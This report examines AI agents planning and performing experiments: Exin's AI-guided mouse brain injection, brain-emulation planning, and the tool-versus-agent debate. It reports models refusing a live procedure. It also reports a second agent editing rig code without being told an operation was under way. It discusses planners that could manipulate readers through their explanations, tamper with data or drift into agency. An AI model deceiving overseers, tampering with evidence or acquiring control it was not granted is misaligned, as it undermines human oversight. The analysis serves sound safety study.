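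Claude Opus 5 then completed a rehearsal with water and graph paper but would not operate on the live mouse. It wrote to the team that its output had been cut off when it began writing the surgical plan, and that the same thing might happen while a needle was in the mouse's brain. "Starting something I can't finish on an anesthetized animal is worse than not starting," it wrote, according to Tom's Hardware. This explanation sounds more like an automatic filter interrupting the model than an objection to operating on mice. But a model's description of its own workings is weak evidence, and Anthropic did not comment.

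Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, accepted the whole task. It chose a therapy that strengthens GABA, a chemical signal that quietens neurons, and an injection site in the lateral entorhinal cortex, a region that earlier studies had linked to this type of seizure. It rejected one alternative because that option had failed in previous research. It then worked out the injection coordinates from three scientific papers and set the volume, speed and waiting times.

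A veterinarian opened the skull, which Exin did not allow the agent to do. The veterinarian also had to approve every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut the power to all the motors. The agent injected 250 nanolitres over about five minutes and checked the camera 32 times during the procedure. In one note, it recorded that about 15% of the dose had been injected and that it saw no bleeding or leakage.

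But the rig had disconnected before the injection. When the agent tried to move the needle again, the rig's safety checks blocked the move because the target was at 34 millimetres on an axis that reached only 30. The agent reported that nothing had moved and declined to retry. The team reset the reference point on the skull and asked again, but the target was still at 34 millimetres. The agent concluded that an outdated reference point was not the cause and refused a third attempt, as NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* describes.

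The agent was right to stop. People had moved the rig by hand during an earlier pause, so its controller no longer had the needle's correct position. But the agent deserves only part of the credit, because the range check blocked the movement before the agent gave any reason to stop. A smaller error that left the target within the 30 millimetres would have passed the check, and someone would have had to notice it another way.

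The agent was not allowed to change the rig's code. NDTV reports that the team corrected the code manually, and Infobae gives a similar account, citing the technology site The Decoder. According to Wired, however, the team gave the job to a second agent, based on Opus 5, without telling it that an operation was under way. The operation took just over an hour, compared with the usual 45 minutes or so. The company says the mouse is recovering well.

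### Choosing, acting and deciding to continue

The experiment combined three abilities that a laboratory can grant an AI separately: choosing what to do, doing it, and deciding whether to take the next step, either within a procedure or after an experiment has ended. The agent had some part in all three, but people kept several of the most important decisions.

| Part of the experiment | Ability | Who had it |
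|---|---|---|
| Goal, animal and list of therapies | Choosing | Exin |
| Therapy, brain region, coordinates and dose | Choosing | The agent |
| Opening the skull | Acting | The veterinarian |
| Moving the needle and injecting | Acting | The agent, with the veterinarian's approval for irreversible steps |
| Going on with the operation | Continuing | The agent and the veterinarian, either of whom could stop it |
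| What to try after this mouse | Continuing | Exin |

On King's scale of scientific autonomy, the agent falls between levels 2 and 3. It chose from a list and acted on its choice, as a level 3 system does, but a person had to agree to the irreversible steps. It did not choose a question or plan a series of experiments, so the case provides little evidence about the broader levels of choice.

The agent could have made the same choice without controlling the needle. It relied on information about the mouse, a spreadsheet and published papers, all of which Exin could have given to a text-only program. The therapy, coordinates and injection settings were short enough to write down for a technician to enter into the rig. If Wired's account of Opus 5.5 is correct, that model did almost exactly this when it planned the experiment and left the injection to someone else.

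Exin's next experiments show why stopping between the choice and the injection can help. The company gave the same 19 candidates to two more models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. All three models chose different mechanisms and brain regions, according to ITHome's *OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol 参与活体小鼠脑手术*. Claude had picked the entorhinal cortex, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the hippocampus, and Grok picked the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch.

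More than one of these therapies might work, but the disagreement is a good reason to ask each model for its evidence before operating. A laboratory could also ask each model the same question 20 times to see how stable its answer is, which would cost very little and use no mice.

EconoTimes' *Exin Compares Three AI-Guided Gene-Therapy Procedures in Mice* (2026) reports that each AI model directed a gene-therapy injection in a separate mouse. Exin plans to check the animals' behaviour and brain activity over several weeks. If one mouse does better than the others, the cause could be the therapy, the injected region, the quality of the injection or the mouse itself. The comparison cannot separate these causes because it has only one mouse for each model.

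Even for a single therapy, one mouse provides little information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the therapy has an even chance of working. If it works, the mouse has an 80% chance of having fewer seizures during the observation period. If the therapy doesn't work, the chance is still 40%, because seizure counts vary naturally. Seeing fewer seizures would raise confidence in the therapy from 50% to 67%, and seeing no reduction would lower it to 25%. The expected information gain is only 0.12 bits of the 1 bit needed to settle the question.

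A planner asked to learn which therapy works would probably have requested several mice for each option, along with control mice that received an injection without the therapy. The controls would show how often seizures decrease anyway, which the example above assumes. But Exin asked its agent to reduce one animal's seizures, so the agent would have had no particular reason to design an informative comparison even with a better needle.

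### What control of the equipment adds

The mouse case showed no gain in speed, which is the usual argument for letting an agent run experiments. The operation took longer than usual, and a veterinarian had to be there throughout. Even eliminating the 45-minute surgery would save little time, because the longest wait is for the therapy to take effect. If that takes three weeks, the cycle would be about 0.15% shorter. Automation could still save a lot of skilled labour in a laboratory that operates on hundreds of mice, but only once people no longer have to prepare and watch each operation.

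Speed matters more when there are many tests and each is short. A yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden reported in 2026 that it had 1,933 candidate hypotheses and used robots to run tests within limits that people set. Yeast suits this work because a failed culture is cheap to replace. Psychology experiments can run online, without robots. In 2025, an AI system ran psychology studies with 288 online participants, and Stanford's auto-psych followed in 2026. Most neuroscience experiments are harder to automate than either, because they need both a living brain and physical equipment.

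An agent that controls the equipment can also correct a procedure while it is happening, for example if the brain starts to bleed halfway through an injection. In one operation, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the camera 59 times and detected a dark red spot where the skull had been opened. It flagged possible bleeding and left the decision to the surgeon. This was a false alarm, since the researchers later said the spot was not abnormal for this kind of surgery, but asking was sensible. Any model with access to the camera could have raised the same alarm, even without controlling the needle.

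Letting the AI control the equipment is most useful when corrections have to happen faster than a person can respond. A program that chooses the next tone for a neuron within a second needs that control. The injection lasted five minutes, with a veterinarian watching and a switch within reach, so software could monitor the images and suggest changes while a person handled the rig.

Another reason to connect agents to laboratories, Ocana-Santero argues, is that models learn mostly from papers, which seldom include the practical knowledge laboratories gain from failed experiments, unexpected faults and the adjustments researchers make as they work. Brain surgery on mice depends heavily on this knowledge. Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has implanted lenses in mouse brains hundreds of times, calls it "more of an art than a science" in Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science*.

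Exin provides some early evidence that an agent can pick up this sort of knowledge. In three consecutive operations, GPT-6.1 Sol had to find bregma and lambda, two landmarks on the skull that surgeons use to locate everything else. A surgeon corrected it after each operation. The system saved the images, measurements and corrections for the next attempt, without retraining the model.

| | At the start | By the third operation |
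|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the landmarks | 169 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Error in position | 0.6 millimetres | 0.3 millimetres |
| Corrections by a person | 4 | 2 |

All three measures improved by about half. But there were only three operations, and the company has not reported a comparison without the model's saved notes. The third skull may have been easier to read. ITHome reports that the lead researcher also considers the sample too small to show that the model has reliably learned the skill.

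If the improvement is real, it came from a record of the surgeon's corrections, and a laboratory could give that record to a planner that never touches the equipment. Such a planner would learn more slowly if people forgot to write things down. An agent at the rig captures details automatically, including small ones nobody would think to record, but cameras and logging software could capture many of the same details while a person operated.

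### Harm that nobody can undo

Exin cannot remove a gene therapy from a mouse's brain, whereas the Chalmers laboratory can discard a bad culture and start again. If the therapy damages the tissue, researchers also lose the chance to study that animal as it was. Correcting the same mistake on paper would take only time. The risk of permanent damage is a good reason to require approval immediately before the irreversible step, as Exin did, and to limit how far the rig can move and how much it can inject.

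Approval works only if the person giving it can judge the plan. A veterinarian can see that a needle is in the wrong place, but may be less able to judge whether the entorhinal cortex is a better target than the hippocampus. It would be safer if a neuroscientist reviewed the choice of target in advance and the veterinarian concentrated on the operation. Tom's Hardware also raises the question of who is accountable when an AI makes the decisions and something goes wrong.

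An agent that stops halfway can also cause harm, even if each decision to stop is reasonable. If it has a probability $p$ of stopping at each of $n$ steps, and these probabilities are independent, its chance of finishing without a stop is:

$$P(\text{finish}) = (1-p)^n$$

The actual rate at which the agent would stop is unknown. If we assume, for illustration, a 1% chance of stopping at each of 32 camera checks, the agent would finish without a stop about 72% of the time. In more than a quarter of operations, someone would have to step in while the animal was under anaesthetic. A long procedure therefore needs an agent that very rarely stops or a person who can take over quickly.

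Sonnet 5 stopped at a fairly safe moment, with the needle still at its reference point on the skull. Ocana-Santero still called the experience frustrating, and said it showed how much a team can come to depend on a model that may refuse partway through a time-limited procedure. Stopping with the needle in the brain would have been much worse, and Opus 5 gave that risk as its reason for not starting. A surgeon who only consults a planner can continue the operation if the planner stops answering.

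A rehearsal may not reveal the problem either. Opus 5 completed the test with water and graph paper and then refused to perform the real operation, although the movements were presumably much the same. Before anaesthetising an animal, a laboratory that wants to rely on an agent would need to test it under realistic conditions, which includes telling it the same things about the animal as in the real operation.

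The refusals did not prevent the experiment, because Exin could switch to another model. A laboratory should therefore not rely on a model's refusal as a safeguard, especially when the model that agrees is less capable than the ones that refused. If Wired's account of the repair is correct, Opus 5 declined to operate on a live mouse but then helped with such an operation by editing the rig's code. In that account, it had not been told that the code would be used on a live animal, which might have changed its response. ynet points out that this was not necessarily a way around the original refusal, since the second agent had only a software task. But the code still affected where a needle would enter a living brain, so whoever approved the change needed to know that, even if the agent did not.

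Ocana-Santero told Wired that human supervision is still essential with live animals and that it is too early to use such an agent on a human brain. His company is experimenting with systems that could open the skull, but it is not yet ready to let them do this on a live animal.

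## Which decisions would brain emulation need a planner to make?

Exin's agent made one choice about one mouse, while a brain emulation programme would involve thousands of choices. Some parts of the work, however, leave little to choose. The two main tasks are to scan a brain's structure, finding every neuron and its connections, and to learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. An emulation needs the scan to reproduce a particular brain and the rules to simulate its activity.

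*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Nobody yet knows what that level should be, or how many of the brain's hundreds of signalling molecules the model has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues call this unresolved question central because, without an answer, it is hard to decide which data to collect first.

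### Mapping everything leaves little to choose

A connectome project images every slice of the brain, so nobody has to decide which neuron would be most informative to look at. This approach used to be very expensive. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing errors.

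Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could be completed in about five years for $100 million. One reason is expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Another is PATHFINDER, tracing software from Google that reduces human correction about 80-fold. He also puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions in the same essay, so the estimate is rough, but either total is a small fraction of the old one. Choosing what to scan becomes less valuable as scanning gets cheaper, since nobody needs to identify the right tenth of a brain if scanning all of it costs little more.

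Laboratories still have to choose an imaging resolution. Imaging a mouse brain would produce about an exabyte of data at 10 nanometres, but only 64 petabytes, about a sixteenth as much, at 25 nanometres. They also have to decide which neurons to correct first in the map. In the largest mapped piece of mouse cortex, a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, people had corrected just over 1,700 axons, the neurons' long output fibres, by January 2025.

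Deciding how many animals to scan is harder. Up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore list a project to map 100 worms among the field's opportunities, but they also suspect that scanning extra worms would be less informative than scanning extra animals of a more variable species. The right number depends on whether the differences affect behaviour, which more scanning alone cannot show.

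### The rules are too numerous to measure exhaustively

No existing or foreseeable technique can record all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at once. Even a complete recording might not be enough, because models with different settings can produce the same activity. Perturbations help researchers tell such models apart, and in a very small animal, researchers can test a large share of the simplest perturbations. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

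This approach becomes impractical when experiments have to perturb neurons together. The worm's 300 neurons make about 45,000 pairs and 4.5 million groups of three. The fruit fly's neurons make almost 10 billion pairs.

Collecting more recordings without choosing them carefully is also slow. Simeon and colleagues pooled data from 284 worms to train networks that predict neural activity, and the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolate from how the error fell with more data, and calculate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Well-chosen perturbations might achieve the same result with far fewer worms, but nobody has measured how many.

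The rules also cover very different lengths of time. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. Its synapses can strengthen or weaken over minutes or hours, and it can grow new ones over days. Most current models leave out the slower changes. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not learn or form lasting memories.

These slower rules are hard to study because reading out a synapse's molecules in detail destroys the neuron. A laboratory would have to grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a particular way, wait for a set time, preserve it and examine it. Each neuron would show the effect at only one moment, so the laboratory would need two neurons to see the effect after an hour and after a day.

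### What better selection could save

In 2026, one author, with an AI's help, roughly estimated the cost of a campaign lasting about a year.

| Measurements of how neurons change | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5 million |
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |

The author does not know how many measurements are needed. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows a single rule throughout the brain. If the rule also depends on the neuron's neighbours and surrounding chemicals, the number could reach 100 million or more.

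Suppose better selection reduced the number of measurements tenfold, as ATLAS did with simulated learners. A programme that would have needed 100 million measurements would then need 10 million, saving $4.5–9 billion. This is more than the author's estimate of about $4 billion for scanning a human brain. If a million measurements were already enough, the same improvement would save at most about $90 million, which is little compared with the cost of the scan. A tenfold saving may be optimistic for living neurons, because ATLAS solved a small, well-understood problem.

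A planner's first job would therefore be to find out which of these situations the programme is in. It could spend $5 million testing whether a few types of neuron still follow the same rules when their neighbours change. The result would help people decide between a $100 million programme and one costing 50 to 100 times as much.

The estimate relies heavily on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so agreement between the two is weak evidence for it. The figures for existing microscopes match, but the $4 billion scan assumes a microscope that combines the speed of one existing system with the resolution of another. The faster system has imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but Zanichelli and colleagues say its resolution is far from sufficient for tracing every neuron.

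Their report contains even less evidence for checking the estimated cost of learning the rules. It describes a 2023 proposal to work out how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments but has no public budget. The estimated price of each measurement, about $50–100 at large scale, seems plausible, but the total also depends on the number of measurements, which is close to a guess.

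Selection also takes time, because a planner that learns from its results has to wait for them, and neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature. If each batch took two months and the laboratory started each one only after analysing the previous one, ten batches would take at least 20 months. The laboratory could overlap batches, because although it has to choose the type of neuron in advance, it can choose the stimulus once the neuron has matured. A sensible planner would probably use a few large batches, even if choosing one neuron at a time would need fewer measurements overall.

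### Which molecules should a scan capture?

Electron microscopes show the shape of a neuron but little of its chemistry. Expansion microscopy can also label particular proteins, which give clues to how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. The scan destroys the brain, so if it leaves out a molecule that turns out to matter, the laboratory may have to start again with another brain.

The largest sets of labels that Zanichelli and colleagues describe cover about 20 proteins in one specimen. The mouse brain contains at least 500 kinds of peptide, small protein-like molecules that include many of the brain's chemical signals. Schons warns that modeling a neuron's activity accurately might require hundreds of different labels. Each round of staining applies about five labels, and the tissue is imaged again each time, so 20 proteins take four rounds and 200 would take 40.

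Laboratories therefore have to choose among molecules, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 from 100 candidates. Adding whichever molecule helps most, one at a time, takes only 1,810 comparisons, but it can miss two molecules that are useful only together.

These comparisons require an animal small enough to measure thoroughly. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual animals (worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies) to find out which details an emulation needs. A laboratory could fit a model to all the data, remove one kind of molecule at a time and see how much worse the predictions become. Schons prefers this sort of test to expert opinion.

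The answer may not apply to larger brains. Many of the worm's neurons use graded electrical signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes common in mammals, and the worm is unusually dependent on chemicals that act outside its synapses. A planner working only with worm data might prioritize molecules that matter less in a mouse, or leave out something that only mammals need. Zebrafish are closer to mammals but have about 100,000 neurons, so they are harder to study as completely as the worm.

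A wrong choice costs much more in a larger brain. Schons expects each connectome after the first to cost tens of millions of dollars for a mouse and tens of billions for a human. A programme could afford to scan several mice with different labels and learn from its mistakes, but it would need to decide which molecules to label before it scanned a human brain.

### When is a small-animal emulation good enough?

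Schons's plan for human emulation depends on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, which he thinks could take three to eight years and about $100 million. The first convincing mouse emulation might then cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human one tens of billions in the late 2040s. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

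A planner would have to decide when the small emulation has succeeded, and the field has no standard test. A 2024 model of the fruit-fly brain reproduced feeding and grooming, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But its builders had silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it from interfering, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

A model can also fail a new test after passing an earlier one. Billeh and colleagues built a detailed model of part of the mouse visual cortex and compared its firing rates and responses to moving patterns with recordings from real mice. Rimehaug and colleagues later found that the model did not match how electrical currents flowed through the layers of the cortex. They improved it by changing the strengths of some connections and adding feedback from other areas.

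A planner could choose tests the way ATLAS chooses experiments, by looking for a combination of neurons to silence for which two equally good models predict different behaviour.

After choosing the tests, a planner would still have to decide how many the emulation must pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 billion mouse programme has a 30% chance of failing because the fly emulation missed something. If another $20 million of tests on flies would reduce that chance to 20%, they would save $100 million on average and be well worth running. If they would reduce it only to 29%, they would save $10 million on average, less than they cost, and it would be better to move on. The calculation is easy, but people would have to estimate the probabilities by judging how much they can learn about a mouse from a fly.

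The table sorts the main decisions into the four levels of choice and shows what a planner could contribute if it had a suitable model and a list of options.

| Decision | Level of choice | What a planner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging resolution, or how long to wait before preserving a neuron | A setting within an experiment | Calculate the best setting for a stated aim |
| Which neurons to correct, measure or perturb next | An experiment from a list | Rank the options, often in batches |
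| Which molecules to label | An experiment from a list, with consequences for the whole programme | Compare sets of labels in small animals |
| Whether a neuron's rules depend on its surroundings | A question to study | Propose the question and tests, for people to judge |
| When to move from fly to mouse, or from mouse to human | A research programme | Estimate risks and costs, with people supplying many of the assumptions |

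Most of the choices would be in the first two rows, so software could make many of them without controlling the programme. But a wrong decision to move on could waste more money than thousands of badly chosen measurements. Whether software needs to pursue its own goals to make that decision well is a separate question.

### Better choices or faster ones?

Suppose an emulation programme takes 20 years and consists of 20 cycles, one after another. In each cycle, people spend three months deciding what to do and nine months preparing tissue, running experiments and collecting results. These numbers are invented to show how the time adds up. If $N$ is the number of cycles, $d$ the time spent deciding in each and $p$ the time that the physical work takes, the total is:

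$$T = N(d + p)$$

A planner that made every decision instantly but needed as many cycles as people do would save five years. One that took as long as people to decide but halved the number of cycles would save ten. Deciding instantly and halving the cycles would save 12.5 years.

The saving is smaller if some of the physical work is unavoidable. The last column assumes that unavoidable scans take up five of the 20 years.

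| | Total if better choices can reduce all the physical work | Total if five years of scanning are unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 20 years | 20 years |
| Instant decisions | 15 years | 15 years |
| Half as many cycles | 10 years | 12.5 years |
| Both | 7.5 years | 10 years |

The quality of the choices matters more than their speed in both columns. In the simpler case, a planner that avoids one cycle in four saves as much time as one that decides instantly. If people took six months over each decision instead of three, and this halved the number of cycles, the programme would finish 7.5 years sooner. People would therefore have plenty of time to read a planner's reasoning and challenge it.

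The example assumes that better planning can halve the number of cycles, which nobody has shown for a real programme. Some cycles also fail for reasons that no planner could foresee. Researchers needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scan the same brain. An AI that chose the right experiment from the start might still have needed many attempts to make the procedure work.

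The physical steps that Schons expects to limit AI's help also set a minimum time for the work. For example, a laboratory needs at least a month of the animal's life to check whether an emulation remembers something for a month. According to the cost estimate, the first human emulation would take at least six months, and more likely over a year, even with superintelligent AI, though this is a rough guess.

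### Should a programme avoid some discoveries?

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether emulation research makes the world safer. The dispute matters most for research on the rules by which neurons learn, because those rules might also help someone build a powerful AI that is not an emulation. Choosing experiments well could also save the most money in this research.

Critics of emulation research argue that its benefits come only at the end. A complete emulation of a person might help control other AI, but researchers would understand parts of the brain well enough to copy them before they could build one. An AI company could take an accurate model of how the cortex learns, enlarge it and train it for its own purposes, without the parts of the brain that make people care about each other. The critics think a programme is much more likely to stop at this harmful middle stage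 than to finish. They also object to filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning, because this could make it more capable without making it more human.

A connectome shows what a brain has learned, but much less about how the cortex learned it. Supporters of connectomics think another connectome would add little to what researchers already know about cortical learning. They expect it to be much more useful for studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain many specialised circuits behind hunger, fear and social feelings. If researchers knew how these circuits produce compassion, they might be able to give an AI something similar.

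The critics accept that connectomics might be an exception, and its supporters share some of their worry about projects that aim for a complete emulation. The two sides disagree mainly about how much risk of speeding up AI is acceptable for a better chance of making it safe. People who mainly want to delay advanced AI see even a small acceleration as a serious harm, while those who expect advanced AI to arrive anyway give more weight to finding out how human motives work.

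According to the cost estimate, $100 million spent on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. This assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, a figure based partly on how few major AI advances have come from it. The critics reply that the past is a poor guide, because neuroscientists have not yet understood enough of the brain to copy its most useful parts. If an emulation programme changed that, its effect could be much larger than the historical average suggests.

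Expected information gain cannot settle which experiments are worth the risk. If an experiment on learning in the cortex and one on social instincts in the hypothalamus would each remove one bit of uncertainty, they would get the same score, even if people considered the first dangerous and the second valuable for safety. A programme could subtract a penalty for risk, but people would have to decide its size. Dangerous experiments may even score higher, because the more a result reveals about how the cortex learns, the more useful it could be to an AI company.

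People would therefore have to decide which questions to leave out before asking a planner to rank the rest. They could also allow a risky experiment and keep its results private, but the critics doubt that a programme large enough to emulate a human brain could keep its methods secret for long.

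## Does planning research over months require an AI with goals?

A brain emulation programme would have to pursue one goal for years while revising its plan as results came in. The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) argues that AI needs to reason over "horizons of days to months" to take biomedical research from a hypothesis to an experiment and then to a better hypothesis. But the review proposes that scientists choose the experiments, while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. An AI may therefore be able to reason about months of work without itself pursuing a goal for months.

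Arguments about tools and agents often confuse three claims. An agent might be useful because it reduces a laboratory's workload. Agents might also let the laboratories that use them overtake those that don't. Or an agent might be necessary because no tool could plan a long research programme well. Only the third claim would require an emulation programme to accept an agent, and it has the weakest support.

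### Showing a plan or carrying it out

Karnofsky argues for tools by comparing two short programs, which the writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both programs begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely consequences and other actions that would score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all modern software. Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its best answers with a score for each. He saw no reason to expect deception from a program whose second step is only to display results. For the hearing laboratory, the action could be a two-year plan, and the parameter could be how much the plan would reduce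 uncertainty about why the response fades.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) extends the idea by describing research as many bounded services. One service might search the literature for the hearing laboratory, another fit models to the recordings, and a third schedule the breeding. Each would stop once it delivered its result. Gwern summarises Drexler as expecting such narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. People would still have to notice when a new paper makes the breeding schedule pointless, or regularly ask another service to review the whole plan.

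Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He first argued that no planner can compare every possible plan, so it has to take short cuts, and the result depends on how it searches as well as on the score that people chose. His example was a program that could solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, which took about 30 years of research and required new methods as well as fast computers. An AI that planned far better than people would probably have to invent methods too, which would make its plans harder to check.

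Yudkowsky also doubted that the summary would be simple. If someone asks why the chess program Deep Blue chose a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The hearing laboratory might get a similar answer if it asked the planning AI why the new mouse line should come before the recording from the thalamus. The AI's builders could require explanations that people understand, but the AI would then have to choose between explanations by predicting how readers would react to each one.

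The choice of score then becomes dangerous. Suppose the program scores well when its readers' beliefs turn out to be accurate. If it predicts that the breeding will fail, the laboratory may move its best technician to other work, which could cause the failure and earn the program a high score. If the score instead depends on how well things turn out, a false explanation that gets people to follow the best plan will score higher than a true one that does not. Yudkowsky argues that the English phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify how the suggestions should be scored.

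A forum post, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, defends tools by separating the choice of an answer from the choice of how to present it. One program could rank the plans, and a second could print the ranking in a fixed layout without scoring how readers respond. The laboratory might occasionally reject a good plan because its explanation was dull, which seems an acceptable drawback. But the post's writer admits that making the distinction this specific left them less confident that nearly all powerful AI would work this way.

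Separating the two choices would not prevent the problem described in *Tools want to become agents*. The AI a laboratory consults may be its most effective resource, so the best plan may be to let that AI do more. In the hearing laboratory, this would look like ordinary good advice, such as connecting the planner to the microscope so that it can choose recordings overnight. A laboratory that accepted every sensible suggestion like this would eventually have an agent, although nobody had decided to build one. It would be safer to make decisions about what the planner can do separately from decisions about the experiments.

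Yudkowsky's main point was that building a safe planning tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a very capable planner is harmless because it only prints plans, but it does not show that writing a long plan requires an agent.

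### Does an agent learn better?

Gwern goes further and argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose the hearing laboratory wants to find the laser brightness at which a neuron starts to fire, and each test gives a clear answer. Locating the threshold to within 1% of the range would take about 100 measurements at evenly spaced levels, but only seven if each test were in the middle of the remaining range. Locating it to within 0.1% would take about 1,000 measurements with the first method and ten with the second. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind from active learning, in which an algorithm picks its own examples.

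This argument matters for experiments because a planner limited to data already collected would be far worse than one that could choose what to collect next. But the halving method does not need a lasting goal or control of the laser, since a person could set each brightness and type in the result. Gwern treats choosing data as a form of agency, whereas in this report a program that picks the next brightness and leaves the rest to a person counts as tool-like. His argument shows that a good planner has to choose what to measure, which is a much weaker requirement than making the measurement itself.

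Many of his other examples happen inside the computer. A neural network can choose which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard case, or which training examples to use next. A planner could make all of these choices and still output only advice.

Gwern also gives a short proof that tools cannot be better. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it does what a tool would do, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool:

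$$\max_{\pi\,\in\,\text{agents}} V(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\,\in\,\text{tools}} V(\pi)$$

Here $V(\pi)$ measures how well system $\pi$ performs. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. He also accepts that someone could agree with the proof and think the two sides are equal. The proof leaves out the harm of losing control of the system, which is the reason for preferring a tool.

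His most relevant point for long programmes is that some skills have to be learned by trial and error. A robot arm moving at random would almost never grip an object, so the robot has to try its best movement, learn from the result and try again. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. By analogy, an AI that ran research programmes might learn to plan them better than one that only read about them.

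The analogy is weak because research programmes provide little practice. If 100 laboratories each ran two-year programmes back to back for a decade, they would produce only 500 final results, each on a different question. Most of the practice would have to come from simulated programmes, and a network that had learned from simulations could simply print its recommendations. Another reply to Gwern is that large models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict fixed data, and that developers can add agency when they need it.

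### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues offer the most developed design for a capable AI without goals. Their Scientist AI combines a world model, which proposes causal theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The system keeps many theories and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. Every ten extra bits needed to state a theory make it 1,024 times less likely before the data are considered. They expect this penalty to count against theories that contain hidden goals, because describing the goals takes extra bits.

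In their research cycle, the AI proposes experiments that would help to separate the competing theories, people carry them out, and the results go back into the data. There are too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose informative ones more often. To produce its training data, the system picks a candidate experiment $d$, draws a plausible theory $\theta$ and simulates a result $y$. It then calculates:

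$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta,d)}{p(y\mid d)}$$

The value is positive when the theory makes the result more likely than it would otherwise be. Averaging this value over many theories and results gives the expected information gain. A second network learns to estimate this average, so the system doesn't have to repeat the simulation for every proposal. Bengio and colleagues conclude that science does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take actions that earn rewards.

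They make a good case for single experiments, but a weaker one for programmes. Their score still undervalues steps like breeding the new mouse line. They also acknowledge that asking the system for plans could bring back the risk of instrumental goals, even without a reward. Picking the plans most likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward, and a goal that is hard to reach safely may lead the search to loopholes in the safety rules.

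Even reducing uncertainty can go wrong, because an AI might tamper with the source of its information. In the hearing laboratory, for example, it could plan to exclude every mouse that gave an awkward result, which would make the answer look more certain. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people rule out such tampering when they define the experiment. To do this, people must be able to recognise tampering, which is easier in one experiment than in a two-year plan.

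In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues add two requirements for training. The first, contextualisation, records most text as somebody's claim. If a paper reports that inhibitory cells cause the fading response, the AI learns that the paper made this claim and treats its truth as a separate question. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that this removes a reason for the AI to imitate harmful behaviour in the training data.

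The second requirement, consequence invariance, is that what happens after people use a prediction must never affect training. A planner would fail this requirement if its developers rewarded it whenever a laboratory accepted its plan. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the AI can forecast how an action would change the world, but training doesn't reward it for causing the change.

Bengio and colleagues then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm when a guardrail checks its answers. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, a pattern that should be rare and that training never rewards directly. The proof does not cover unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it applies to harms that are very unlikely to happen by chance. A laboratory can easily spend two years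 on the wrong cells by chance, so the proof gives little assurance that a research plan is good. They also specify what contextualisation should achieve but do not yet give an algorithm for it.

Researchers could ask Scientist AI for predictions as if its answers would have no effect on the world, which is meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. One objection from critics is that people want predictions in order to act on them, so the forecasts may not hold once people do. This is hardly a problem for predicting how a mouse's neurons respond, since the forecast doesn't change their response. It could be a serious problem for predicting whether a rival laboratory will publish first or a funder will pay for the mouse line.

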